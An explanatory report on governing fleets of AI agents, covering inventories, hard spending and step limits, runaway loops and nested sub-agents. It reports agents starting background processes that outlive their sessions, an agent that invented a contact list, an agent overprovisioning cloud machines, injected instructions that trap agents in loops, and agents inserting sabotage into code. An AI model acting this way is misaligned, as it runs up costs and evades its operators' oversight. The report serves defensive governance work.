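# Governing large fleets of AI agents: limits set at creation, agent inventories and the risk of unlisted agents without limits

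## What is a fleet of AI agents, and what does it mean for an agent to have limits?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending an email, and receives the result, until it stops or someone stops it. A fleet is all the agents that one organisation runs, no matter who in the organisation created them. Some organisations now have tens or hundreds of thousands of agents, and an agent can work for hours and spend money while nobody watches.

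To govern a fleet, an organisation must at least know which agents exist and cap what each one can use. It keeps an inventory, which records each agent's owner, purpose and limits. A limit is a cap on the money or time an agent uses, the number of steps it takes, the number of further agents it starts, or the number of tokens it uses. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token. Without limits, a fault can turn into a runaway, in which an agent keeps consuming resources without making useful progress.

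### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

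Each turn of the loop uses resources. The model call uses tokens, which cost money. The tool call takes time and computing power, and may use an outside service that charges per query. Waiting can also use up tokens, as when an agent sleeps in a loop until automated tests finish. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) records the software founder Clement Pang's advice to have the agent write a small monitoring program instead, which wakes it only on a signal.

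Each turn also sends more tokens than the last, because the prompt keeps growing. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each turn adds *k*, *n* turns send *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. With a first prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 added per turn, ten turns send 95,000 tokens and a hundred turns send 5.45 million, about 57 times as many. Bolin agrees that the data sent grows quadratically, but says that caching (reusing the computation for the part of the prompt that hasn't changed) makes the computation needed to run the model grow roughly linearly. This only works while the earlier part of the prompt stays identical. An early version of Codex's support for external tools listed the tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented caching from working. Two runs with the same number of steps can therefore need quite different amounts of computation.

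Codex has some ceilings, but they apply only to parts of a run. Its command tool accepts a timeout, which covers a single command. The model's context window limits the number of tokens in one model call, but it doesn't cap the total for the run. When a conversation grows past a set size, Codex automatically replaces the history with a shorter version and continues. Unless somebody interrupts it, the loop Bolin describes ends when the model stops calling tools, and some developers try to delay even that. Pang's system for coordinating agents, Intent, gives the model a hint whenever a finished task unlocks another one, because models often stop too early.

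### Where agents come from

Developers write agents in code, or run ready-made ones on their own machines. In TechTarget's interview *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, whose company Roval sells software for governing agents, describes developers who build an agent as a side project, let it do real business work, then change jobs and forget to turn it off. Baum has a product to sell, but vendors aren't the only ones concerned. *How Microsoft Does IT* (Powers, Jangir and Johnson, 2026), a slide deck from Microsoft's own IT department, includes agents built on laptops among those administrators have to cover.

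Staff who don't program can build agents with low-code tools by describing them in a form or in plain language. The tools in the Microsoft deck range from a simple builder for any employee, whose agents only retrieve information, to tools whose agents can act autonomously and reach channels outside the company. People can build agents very quickly this way. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, which Google sponsored, reports that users built more than 40,000 agents in the first week after Google's agent designer arrived on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The department's AI chief had expected them to build a handful.

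Other agents arrive inside purchased software. Baum estimates that a single subscription product might contain three, five or ten AI features that each behave as an independent agent, and many of them are switched on by default. A customer can reverse that default. At Microsoft, Powers and colleagues keep new third-party apps off until they pass certification and approval.

Finally, agents can start other agents. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom note in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that some systems can create sub-agents for parts of a task without a person's involvement. These sub-agents are hard to see from outside. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of users of the coding agent Claude Code ran only one or two agents at a time, and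 4.7% ran four or more, but the data couldn't show whether a session had started sub-agents of its own. An agent can also start its own replacement, as with the long-running agents Pang described, which brief a new agent and then shut down. A step counter attached to the old agent would presumably restart at zero in the new one, unless somebody had tied it to the task.

### An invoice checker and its limits

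In a hypothetical example, an accountant at a manufacturing company uses a low-code tool to build an agent that checks incoming invoices. Provisioning is the creation step in which an agent gets its identity, credentials, tools and place to run. This agent gets its own account, a key for a model provider, read access to the invoice mailbox and the purchase orders, access to a paid service that looks up suppliers' company records, and a 2 a.m. slot on the company's scheduler. Each night it compares new invoices with the orders, looks up any supplier it can't match, and leaves a list of discrepancies for the morning.

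Eighteen months later the company buys accounting software that does the same job. Someone should now retire the agent by taking it off the scheduler, revoking its credentials and closing its entry in the inventory. But the accountant has moved to another department, and the agent still runs at 2 a.m.

These are the limits it could have carried, with made-up values:

| Limit | Value for the invoice checker | A failure it would contain |
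|---|---|---|
| Spend | $20 a night, model and lookups together | Any expensive mistake, whatever the cause |
| Tokens | 3 million a night | Someone attaches a 900-page contract to an invoice |
| Running time | 2 hours a run | A tool hangs and the agent keeps retrying |
| Steps | 400 turns of the loop per run | The agent repeats the same search all night |
| Simultaneous runs | 1 | A second run starts before the first has finished |
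| Sub-agents | 3 a night, which can't start any themselves | Delegation branches out of control |
| Expiry date | 31 December, unless the owner renews | The agent outlives its purpose |

The limit on simultaneous runs is useful because duplicated work is common in real systems. *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness*, from Abnormal AI, describes agents that investigate suspicious emails. When copies of one email reach many recipients at a customer, the later requests join the investigation already under way. Over two months in autumn 2026, the company also counted about 1.04 million duplicate requests that it could answer from a finished investigation.

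A number in the table restricts an agent only if it is a hard limit, meaning that the system stops the agent or refuses further use at that point. With only an alert, the accountant might get an email at 3 a.m. saying that the agent has spent $20, and the agent would keep spending until the accountant woke up and stopped it.

With hard limits on everything costly that it uses, the invoice checker is a bounded agent. An unbounded agent is one for which at least one costly resource has no hard limit, and it can be unbounded while looking well controlled. Suppose the company had set only the step limit. Four hundred steps sounds strict, but the most the agent could spend is

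number of runs × steps per run × highest cost of one step,

and the step limit fixes only the middle term. Say the lookup service accepts suppliers in batches, at 50 cents each. One mistaken request for all 40,000 suppliers on file costs $20,000, and it takes a single step. Or the accountant mistypes the schedule, and the agent runs every minute instead of every night: 1,440 runs a day, each one comfortably within its 400 steps. Sub-agents with step counters of their own would add further terms. A step limit does bound the money if the company also caps the other two factors, but then somebody has to know the price of every tool. It's simpler to cap spending directly, as long as the cap covers the lookup service's bill as well as the model provider's.

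The expiry date turns the nightly spending cap into a cap on total spending. Without it, an agent capped at $20 a night could spend $7,300 a year for as long as the scheduler keeps running it.

### How much, as against what

A permission allows an agent to take a type of action, and a limit caps how much of that action it can take. The invoice checker has permission to query the lookup service, but that permission alone would allow it to make 40,000 queries as well as one.

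Much of the six agencies' guidance concerns permissions, and one of its scenarios shows why limits can't replace them. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, and an attacker who has compromised a minor tool uses that access to alter contracts and approve payments. This might take only a few calls and a few cents' worth of tokens, so a limit on the agent's own consumption wouldn't prevent it. In another scenario, a small flaw in how several agents coordinate makes them repeatedly replan and hand subtasks to each other until the traffic strains the system. A permissions check might not stop this, because each call could be allowed.

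An agent with permission to edit its own settings, or to create new agents with fresh budgets, can get around its limits.

### Listed and limited

Whether an agent is in the inventory and whether it is bounded are separate facts, so the invoice checker could be in any of four positions:

| | Bounded | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| **In the inventory** | IT knows whom to call, and a bad night costs $20 | IT knows whom to call, but nothing stops the agent in the meantime |
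| **Not in the inventory** | IT doesn't know the agent exists, but a cap on its key still holds | Nobody knows to look, and the first sign of trouble may be the bill |

The top right cell deserves more attention than it tends to get, because a complete inventory can be mistaken for control. Microsoft's Agent 365 automatically collects details about agents. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) lists an agent's owner, the platform it came from, where it is published, its lifecycle stage and its intended users as examples. These details help when something goes wrong, but an agent could have every field filled in and still have no spending limit.

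The bottom left cell is less alarming than it sounds, at least for one agent. If the accountant's key stops working at $20 a night, it does so whether or not anyone has listed the agent. But nobody at the company would think to retire an unlisted agent.

### How large fleets are

The figure with the widest scope is a forecast by Gartner (2026), a firm that sells advice to IT departments. Gartner predicts that the average Fortune Global 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Gartner doesn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at these numbers.

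Some organisations have published counts of their own. In March 2026, Microsoft, which has about 200,000 employees, reported in *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* that it could see more than 500,000 agents internally. That may overstate the number of agents, since Powers and colleagues, a month later, give "500k+" as a count of apps and agents together. McKinsey's chief executive has said the company has 40,000 people and, on different occasions, 20,000 agents and closer to 25,000, according to IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future*. GE Appliances has a little over 800 agents in its factories, warehouses and supply chain, according to PYMNTS's *800 AI Agents Now Run GE Appliances’ Factory Floor*. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, puts the Pentagon's count at more than 100,000 custom agents in July, while the Google-sponsored article puts it at more than half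 a million in November. Perhaps the fleet grew fivefold in four months, or the two sources count different things.

Most of these numbers count agents that have been created, and many of those agents do very little. Microsoft's half a million agents produced about 65,000 responses a day, so even if each response came from a different agent, about 87% of the agents produced none on a typical day. According to Williams in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*, the Pentagon's agents handled around 25,000 sessions a day, so at most a quarter of the first 100,000 were in use on a typical day. An idle agent costs almost nothing, but it may still hold working credentials.

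Other figures measure how active agents are. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The company's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each running agent made about 45 decisions an hour on average. At Abnormal AI, agents completed about 77,800 runs a day for email investigations alone. A single inventory entry can also represent a lot of activity. Redmond Channel Partner reports that one Microsoft agent, Cowork, had 58,000 active users within the company.

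Gartner's figure of 150,000 therefore looks believable as a count of the agents that employees at a very large company will have created by 2028. Microsoft, which sells the tools, may have passed it already. There is much less evidence that so many agents will be doing work on a given day.

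## How does a single agent come to run without limit?

An agent's run ends when the model returns a final answer instead of another tool call. A result as ordinary as an error message can prompt the model, or the program around it, to make another call. If every result does this and nothing limits the number of calls, the run doesn't end.

### Retries that never succeed

Retrying makes sense when an error is temporary, such as when a service is briefly overloaded. But suppose the invoice checker's supplier lookup fails because the company's subscription has lapsed. The agent tries again and gets the same error, because the subscription is still lapsed. Waiting longer between attempts makes the loop less expensive to run but doesn't end it. Retries can also multiply when both the program and the model retry. If the program tries each failing lookup five times before reporting the failure,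 and the model calls the same lookup ten times, the service receives 50 requests.

An agent can run without limit when its model's output keeps failing. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched published source code for loops that could run forever, and one of their examples is LiteRAG, an open-source project. Its planner asks a language model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and asks again. It also asks again if the plan parses but the program rejects it. The loop has no cap on attempts, no timeout and no token budget, so it will continue for as long as the model gets the format wrong, with one model call per attempt.

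### Tasks that never count as finished

An agent can also keep going when every tool call succeeds. *Runaway Tool Loops*, a page from PolicyLayer, which sells controls on agents' tool calls, describes goals so vague that no tool result can show they have been met. If the accountant had told the invoice checker to "make sure our suppliers are legitimate", it could always look up one more record, because each lookup would return relevant information but never enough to settle the question.

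In source code, this often appears as a loop that only the model's output can end. Hou and colleagues found one in a virtual assistant that the chipmaker NVIDIA publishes as a template for other developers. If the model returns neither a tool call nor any text, the code adds a message telling it to respond with real output and calls it again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The second attempt presumably usually works, so a developer could test the assistant for weeks without noticing the problem. If the model keeps returning nothing, the code keeps adding the same message, and each call costs slightly more because the prompt is longer.

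Another of their examples, from a project called bisheng, handles web searches for one provider's models. An outer loop calls the model, and an inner loop goes through the tool calls it requests. The code has a break command that somebody skimming it would take for an exit, but the command ends only the inner loop. The outer loop continues for as long as the model keeps requesting tools.

Hou and colleagues don't count an exit as a limit if it depends on the model's output. That seems right, because a limit matters only when the model doesn't stop by itself.

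### Why each call looks normal while the total grows

Any single call from a runaway agent is likely to look normal. The agent has permission to make it, the price is ordinary, and the service answers as usual. But it may be the four-thousandth such call that night, and neither the model nor the tool necessarily has that count. The model's prompt includes the history of the run, but not the amount spent unless someone has arranged to add it. According to PolicyLayer, in all such loops whatever decides on the next call can't see what it will cost.

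A loop is easy to detect when an agent repeats an identical call. In other loops the steps vary, as when an agent rewords the same search each time or two agents discuss a slightly different point in every message. To recognise these as runaways, an observer would have to judge whether the agents are making progress, which is much harder than counting identical calls.

The calls also become more expensive as the history grows. In the earlier example, where each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth turn sends 104,000, almost 21 times as many as the first, and the second half of the run sends 2.7 times as many as the first half. By step 20, the customer has paid to send the original prompt 20 times but the result of step 19 only once. Splunk's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI* overstates this when it says the customer has paid for the same history 20 times. Even with caching, an agent that gets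 stuck late in a long task wastes more per turn than one that gets stuck at the start.

This growth can also end a run. In the same example, the prompt reaches 200,000 tokens at turn 196, and a model with a context window of that size can't accept the next prompt. By then the agent has sent about 20 million tokens in total. A program that automatically shortens its history, as Codex does, removes this unintended limit. A loop that sends the same short prompt every time never reaches it, so it can continue at a constant price for as long as somebody pays.

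### How often these loops appear in source code

To find such loops, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop"), a program that analyzes an agent's source code without running it. It first lists the loops, model calls, tool calls and limits in a project's Python files, and every place where the code adds to a stored history. Many of the connections between these aren't visible in the code because developers usually build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made parts. A developer may register a tool in one file for the framework to call later from somewhere else. IAL-Scan therefore includes descriptions of how eight common frameworks behave.

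It then draws a graph with an arrow from each item to every item it can lead to, and looks for circuits, where execution can return to a point it has already passed. A circuit is a candidate if the agent can reach it in normal use, repeating it costs money or lengthens the history, and no limit covers it.

A program can contain a limit and still run forever, so a check has to establish that the limit covers the whole loop. Suppose one agent writes a report, another grades it, and the program sends it back until the grade is high enough. The developer has capped the writer at ten turns, but each rejection gives the writer ten more, and nothing caps the number of rejections. IAL-Scan would report this program because the outer loop has no limit.

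Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 projects from GitHub, a site where developers publish code, and it found 340 possible faults. A language model discarded those that looked harmless or bounded, and two of the researchers checked the remaining 74 by hand. They confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects. In the other six cases, the code had an effective limit, but in a place where IAL-Scan could not easily trace it, such as a counter outside the loop.

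| What repeats without an effective limit | Confirmed faults | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents | 14 | 13 |
| A cycle in a predefined workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that set an agent off again | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, or grading and redoing work | 5 | 4 |

All 68 loops lacked a strong limit on the repeated path. The other causes overlap. In 28 loops a tool's result could trigger the retry, in 26 the model's output determined when to stop, and in 23 there was no proper exit. The history grew in only 19, so most of these loops probably wouldn't stop by filling the context window.

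The 47 projects are 0.7% of those examined, a smaller share than the alarm about infinite loops might suggest. The true share is probably somewhat higher. When the authors reviewed alerts from two simpler methods, they found seven faults that IAL-Scan had missed. They also left out agents that make no progress for reasons that can't be detected in the code, such as a vague goal. They counted a framework's default limit as a limit, so some developers may have avoided the fault without setting a limit themselves.

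It's harder to say how much harm these faults caused. They are flaws in code, and the study didn't observe the loops running out of control. A spending cap on the company's account with the model provider could stop any of them, and it wouldn't appear in the source code. But a project can also pass this test and still be unbounded, as the invoice checker would be with only a step limit.

### Two agents answering each other

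When two agents exchange messages, each one's output becomes the other's next task. PolicyLayer describes a loop in which the first agent produces work, the second criticises it, the first revises it, and the second finds something new to criticise. Both are doing their jobs, but neither has been told how many rounds are enough.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to produce such a loop during a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent around the clock, and had email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted command-line access to their own machines. The idea for the loop test came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down. It turned out that a user had been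 prompting them every few messages to write more.

The researchers then tried to cause a loop. They asked one agent, Ash, to contact another, Flux, and compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. It sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes. Next, a researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. That exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

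The second result is less alarming than it sounds, because the instruction required every reply to contain a question and the agents did as they were told. It shows that they will carry out a request that has no end, which is a weaker finding than that they fall into loops by themselves. The 60,000 tokens is also a small amount, since the ten-turn run in the earlier example sends 95,000 and an agent could finish it in minutes. A loop's duration is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens it uses.

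The researcher who started the relay didn't own the agents, however, so somebody else paid for the tokens. An outsider could exploit this. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which planted instructions drew agents into infinite loops more than 80% of the time. For example, a fraudulent supplier might add a line to an invoice telling the agent to repeat the lookup until the supplier's status changes.

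The relay also led Ash and Flux to design a protocol for coordinating agents and write it up as a reusable skill, though nobody had requested either. Anyone glancing at the conversation would have seen two agents working on a project.

In a far more expensive story that circulates widely online, four agents were doing market research when two of them began asking each other for further analysis and continued for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story to a post on the blogging site Medium. PolicyLayer, which repeats it, couldn't find a named company that had lost the money or a conventional incident report.

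Two other retellings do supply names. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the loss to GetOnStack, which was developing a product to prevent this kind of problem. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* attributes it to an engineer, Teja Kusireddy. But neither name comes with a formal incident report, and the figures conflict. ZenML puts the cost at $47,000 over four weeks, while the four weekly bills that PolicyLayer lists ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) total $25,658. The story may be true, but it's too poorly documented to serve as evidence.

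### Processes that keep running after the agent has finished

An agent with access to a command line can start other programs, and these don't necessarily stop when the agent does. Shapira and colleagues saw this happen after a fairly innocent request. They asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that file for signs that it was out of date, so that every check would change the file being checked. They expected this might trap Ash in a loop. Instead Ash started two background scripts that were both infinite loops, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported that the setup was complete.

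A researcher then asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash correctly said that this would waste resources and that the processes would be hard to stop later, but it left the two existing processes running and offered to build a version that would scale better. During the nine-day relay, Flux also scheduled a recurring job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

An earlier request had gone much better, when the researchers asked Ash to keep checking its files for recent changes until there were none. Ash checked at longer and longer intervals for about three minutes, then stopped. Unlike the monitoring request, this one included an end condition. This is only one agent on two occasions, but it suggests that some of these processes run forever because nobody said when they should stop.

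A limit on the agent's own loop wouldn't stop these processes. Ash's run ended normally after a modest number of steps, and a script that only updates a file uses no tokens, only a little computing power for as long as the machine is on. The monitoring programs that Pang recommends to save tokens carry the same risk unless the agent sets when each one should stop.

A recurring job costs more if it triggers a model run. A job that does so every five minutes triggers 288 runs a day. By default, OpenClaw runs each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, which makes 48 runs a day even if nothing does.

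### Repeated creation of cloud machines

Cloud providers rent out computers that a program can create with a single command, and they charge for each one until somebody deletes it. One tool call can therefore start charges that continue without any further calls. If the agent reruns the command to get a better result, it may create a second set of machines while the first is still running.

An agent seems to have run without limit in May 2026 on DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise with the technology that runs the backbone of the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) gives a first-hand account from the network's side. On 9 May an account called JertLinc3522 asked DN42's administrators for help with joining. The message said it came from a friendly AI agent whose user wanted it to connect to the network and index it. The user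 had set a deadline of the following week, when the agent's key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, would expire. Members took the request to mean that the agent would scan the network to find which machines and services were reachable.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that members estimated a rented server costing $5 a month could have done the job. The agent chose five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit-per-second network connection, and added load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. It then repeatedly applied its template, the file that tells AWS what to create, which duplicated the whole set.

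The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours and reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30, or roughly $270 an hour. InfoQ reports that the operator noticed only when AWS charged the card, because AWS's billing data can lag by up to a day, and that AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

The agent's one limit was the expiry date on its key, which was far too late to help. At the same rate, a full week would have cost about $45,700. Once the key expires, the agent can no longer create machines or delete the ones it has, but the existing machines keep running and AWS continues to charge for them.

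DN42's members may have helped keep the agent going, as people did in the false alarm in *Agents of Chaos*. Lan Tian's post has a section on trying "LLM tarpits" against the agent. These traps keep a language model busy by feeding it endless worthless material.

The evidence is also open to doubt. Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls on agents' spending, points out that outsiders can't readily check the original request or the email about the bill, so the figures rest on Lan Tian's account and the operator's reports. The Context's *Three agent mishaps, one root cause* (2026) reports that Lan Tian later conceded that "bankrupted" was an exaggeration, and that some readers suspect an impostor wrote part of the operator's later messages. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one reader couldn't tell whether the incident was real or performance art.

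The bill is at least plausible, since an agent with an unrestricted AWS key can easily spend that much in a day. According to Lan Tian's chat logs, as reported by InfoQ, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might well have picked a smaller machine, but AWS also lets customers block expensive machine types, which would have made this agent's mistake less expensive.

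### Sub-agents that start sub-agents

The numbers grow fastest when agents can create more agents. Suppose an agent splits its task among three sub-agents, each of which splits its part among three more, and so on for five generations. That makes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 sub-agents, or 364 agents with the original. If each has its own cap of 400 steps, together they can take 145,600 steps without any agent exceeding its cap. No agent has started more than three others, so each one's behaviour looks reasonable.

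Agents can also delegate in a circle, as when one passes a subtask to a second, which lacks the right tool and passes it back. In 17 of the 68 faults that Hou and colleagues confirmed, a tool call could lead back into an agent. They also cite a 2024 complaint from a user of CrewAI, one of the eight frameworks, that letting agents delegate had led to an infinite loop.

There is less evidence of runaway agents that start other agents. The DN42 agent apparently started a sub-agent to join the network's chat, but the bill came from machines rather than sub-agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, the loops involved agents that people had set up. There may be less evidence because many systems don't let sub-agents start their own sub-agents, or because few people have looked for it.

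Limiting the number of generations does more to control the total number of agents than limiting how many sub-agents each agent can start. The invoice checker can start up to three sub-agents, and these can't start any themselves, so there are never more than four agents in a night. If the company let the invoice checker start nine, there would be at most ten. If it kept the limit at three but let sub-agents start their own, with no cap on generations, there would be no maximum.

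## Why does a fleet multiply the exposure, and why do limits on each agent not make the total safe?

Exposure is the amount that could be lost before anyone or anything stops the loss. For a single runaway agent, it depends on how fast the agent spends and how long it runs before someone notices. In an illustrative case, each agent has a 0.1% chance of a runaway in any month, a runaway costs $50 an hour, and nobody notices for 72 hours. One runaway costs $3,600. A hard limit of $100 would stop the agent after two hours.

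The 0.1% is a guess, and we can't measure the actual rate from published incidents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets from public bug reports on 21 frameworks. Khan searched for overruns, so the cases show that they recur, but not how many agents ran without one.

### Runaways that happen independently

If each agent independently has a chance *p* of a runaway in a given month, the chance that a fleet of *n* agents has at least one runaway that month is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

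| Agents | Chance of at least one runaway in a month | Expected monthly loss without caps | Expected monthly loss with $100 caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | $36 | $1 |
| 100 | 10% | $360 | $10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $3,600 | $100 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | $36,000 | $1,000 |

A team with ten agents would wait about eight years, on average, for its first runaway, while a company with 1,000 of the same agents would see one a month. The team could reasonably conclude from its own experience that caps aren't worth the trouble.

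Without caps, the expected loss is $3.60 per agent per month, so it grows only in proportion to the fleet. Independent runaways become easier to budget for as their number grows. With 1,000 agents, 37% of months have no runaway and an occasional month has four. With 100,000 agents, nearly every month has between 70 and 130, and the company could treat them as a running cost.

### When some agents have no cap

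Suppose the company has capped 900 of its 1,000 agents. The capped agents cost it an expected $90 a month and the 100 uncapped agents cost an expected $360, so a tenth of the fleet causes 80% of the expected loss. If only 27 agents lacked a cap, they would still cost about as much as the other 973 together.

In this example each new cap saves $3.50 a month, whichever agent gets it. Halving the 900 existing caps to $50 would save $45 and probably interrupt some legitimate work. Capping 13 more agents would save slightly more without changing the limits on any other agent.

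The uncapped agents are also unlikely to be typical. Some may cost too little to be worth capping, but others lack a cap because nobody knows they exist, and for those 72 hours is an optimistic estimate of how long a runaway would last. If each runaway took 30 days to notice, it would cost $36,000, and the uncapped tenth of agents would account for 98% of the expected loss.

### One fault in every agent

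If the 1,000 runaways were independent, the chance of all of them happening in the same month would be 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰. But agents in a fleet often share a template, a model or a gateway (a service that their model calls pass through), and a fault in any of these can affect all the agents that share it at once. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses the term when several components fail within a selected period because of a single shared cause and a mechanism that couples them.

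Suppose the company updates the template for all its agents and the new version has a faulty retry rule. If all 1,000 agents run away, the loss is $3.6 million without caps and $100,000 with them. A 1% monthly chance of such a fault would add $36,000 to the expected monthly loss without caps, ten times the expected loss from independent runaways. Individual caps reduce both expected losses by the same factor, so the shared fault remains the larger problem.

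The company therefore also needs a cap on total spending. This cap can be well below the sum of the individual caps, because each agent needs room for an unusually busy day but the agents won't normally all be busy at once. If each of 1,000 agents has a $100 daily cap but typically spends $10, the fleet spends about $10,000 a day. A total cap of $20,000 would allow twice the usual spending and cut the worst case from $100,000 to $20,000.

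A shared fault can also be too small to trigger any individual cap. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes one in LiteLLM's gateway. A version the company released on 4 July 2026 moved certain messages from the middle of a conversation to the start of the prompt. Each move broke caching, so the provider had to process the conversation again. Writing a token to the cache costs at least 12.5 times as much as reading it. Customers who reported the fault had been spending two to three times as much per day for the same usage.

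Every response was correct, so the fault showed only in the cache statistics and the bill. One customer noticed the fault on 6 July and reported it on 8 July, and LiteLLM released a fix two days later. In the example fleet, a fault of this size would raise each agent's spending from $10 to perhaps $25 a day. No agent would come near its $100 cap, but the fleet would reach its $20,000 cap before the end of the first day.

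A similar fault affected Claude Code in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change on 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which also broke caching. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The company took over a week to find the cause and released the fix on 10 April.

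A much more expensive example involves conventional software. On 1 August 2012, a badly deployed update caused an order-routing program at the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, found that Knight had set capital thresholds for the whole firm but that its controls couldn't block orders that exceeded them. Knight had received 97 automated emails about an error in the router before the market opened, but didn't act on them.

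### Agents that run on the same model

The risk from a shared model is harder to assess, because a failure may not come from an update. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one malicious prompt or unusual case can trigger failures in every agent that runs on the same model.

There is evidence that such agents make mistakes together, though it comes from question answering rather than runaways. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents got the same forecasting questions wrong, and found a correlation of about 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different models. If *n* agents have correlation *ρ*, they provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ten agents were therefore worth about 1.4 independent agents if they shared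 a model, and about 2.2 if they used different models.

Mixing models therefore helps, but less than one might hope. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study of more than 350 models. When two of them both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Agents can also pick up a mistake from their surroundings, whatever model they use. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025 an agent running on OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days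 searching for it, although people kept telling them it wasn't real.

### Less attention for each agent

So far, the example assumes that someone notices a runaway after 72 hours, however large the fleet. But as *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out, a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but can't do so for hundreds, and must choose which to look at.

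Suppose one person inspects 20 agents a day in rotation. In a fleet of 20, a runaway lasts 12 hours on average before the next inspection and costs $600. In a fleet of 1,000, each agent is inspected every 50 days, so a runaway lasts 25 days on average and costs $30,000. The expected monthly loss for the whole fleet rises from $12 to $30,000. A fleet 50 times larger loses 2,500 times as much because it has 50 times as many runaways and each lasts 50 times as long.

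Even one agent can write faster than a person can read. *ParallelPilot* (2026) cites a measurement that coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about five. It would take six to nine people to keep up with an agent that wrote continuously.

Warnings can direct attention to the right agent, but people often ignore them. In another study that *ParallelPilot* cites, more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage, and 94% missed it. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code. The developers were reviewing code rather than bills, so the percentages may not apply here. Still, an organisation shouldn't count on someone reacting to an alert within 72 hours.

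### Sub-agents with their own caps

A fleet can also grow during a task, when sub-agents start sub-agents of their own. If each agent starts five sub-agents and this continues for four generations, one agent becomes 781 (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625). If each has its own $100 cap, a task that its owner expects to cost at most $100 can cost up to $78,100.

Some current defaults allow even more. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* allows each agent up to five active sub-agents and lets delegation run through five generations. If every agent used its full allowance, 3,906 agents would be active at once. The limit of five does protect against one agent starting too many others, as OpenClaw says, but the total still multiplies because each nested agent gets its own allowance.

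In Claude Code, Anthropic applies the main limit to the whole session. Sub-agents can nest three layers deep by default, but once 20 are running, an attempt by any agent in the tree to start another normally fails. Anthropic doesn't limit how many a session can start in total, so 20 at a time could keep running for as long as the session lasts. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives stricter defaults for Codex, with one layer of sub-agents and six open threads.

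Stopping an agent may not stop the sub-agents it started. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running afterwards with nobody aware of them.

### Making several agents share a budget

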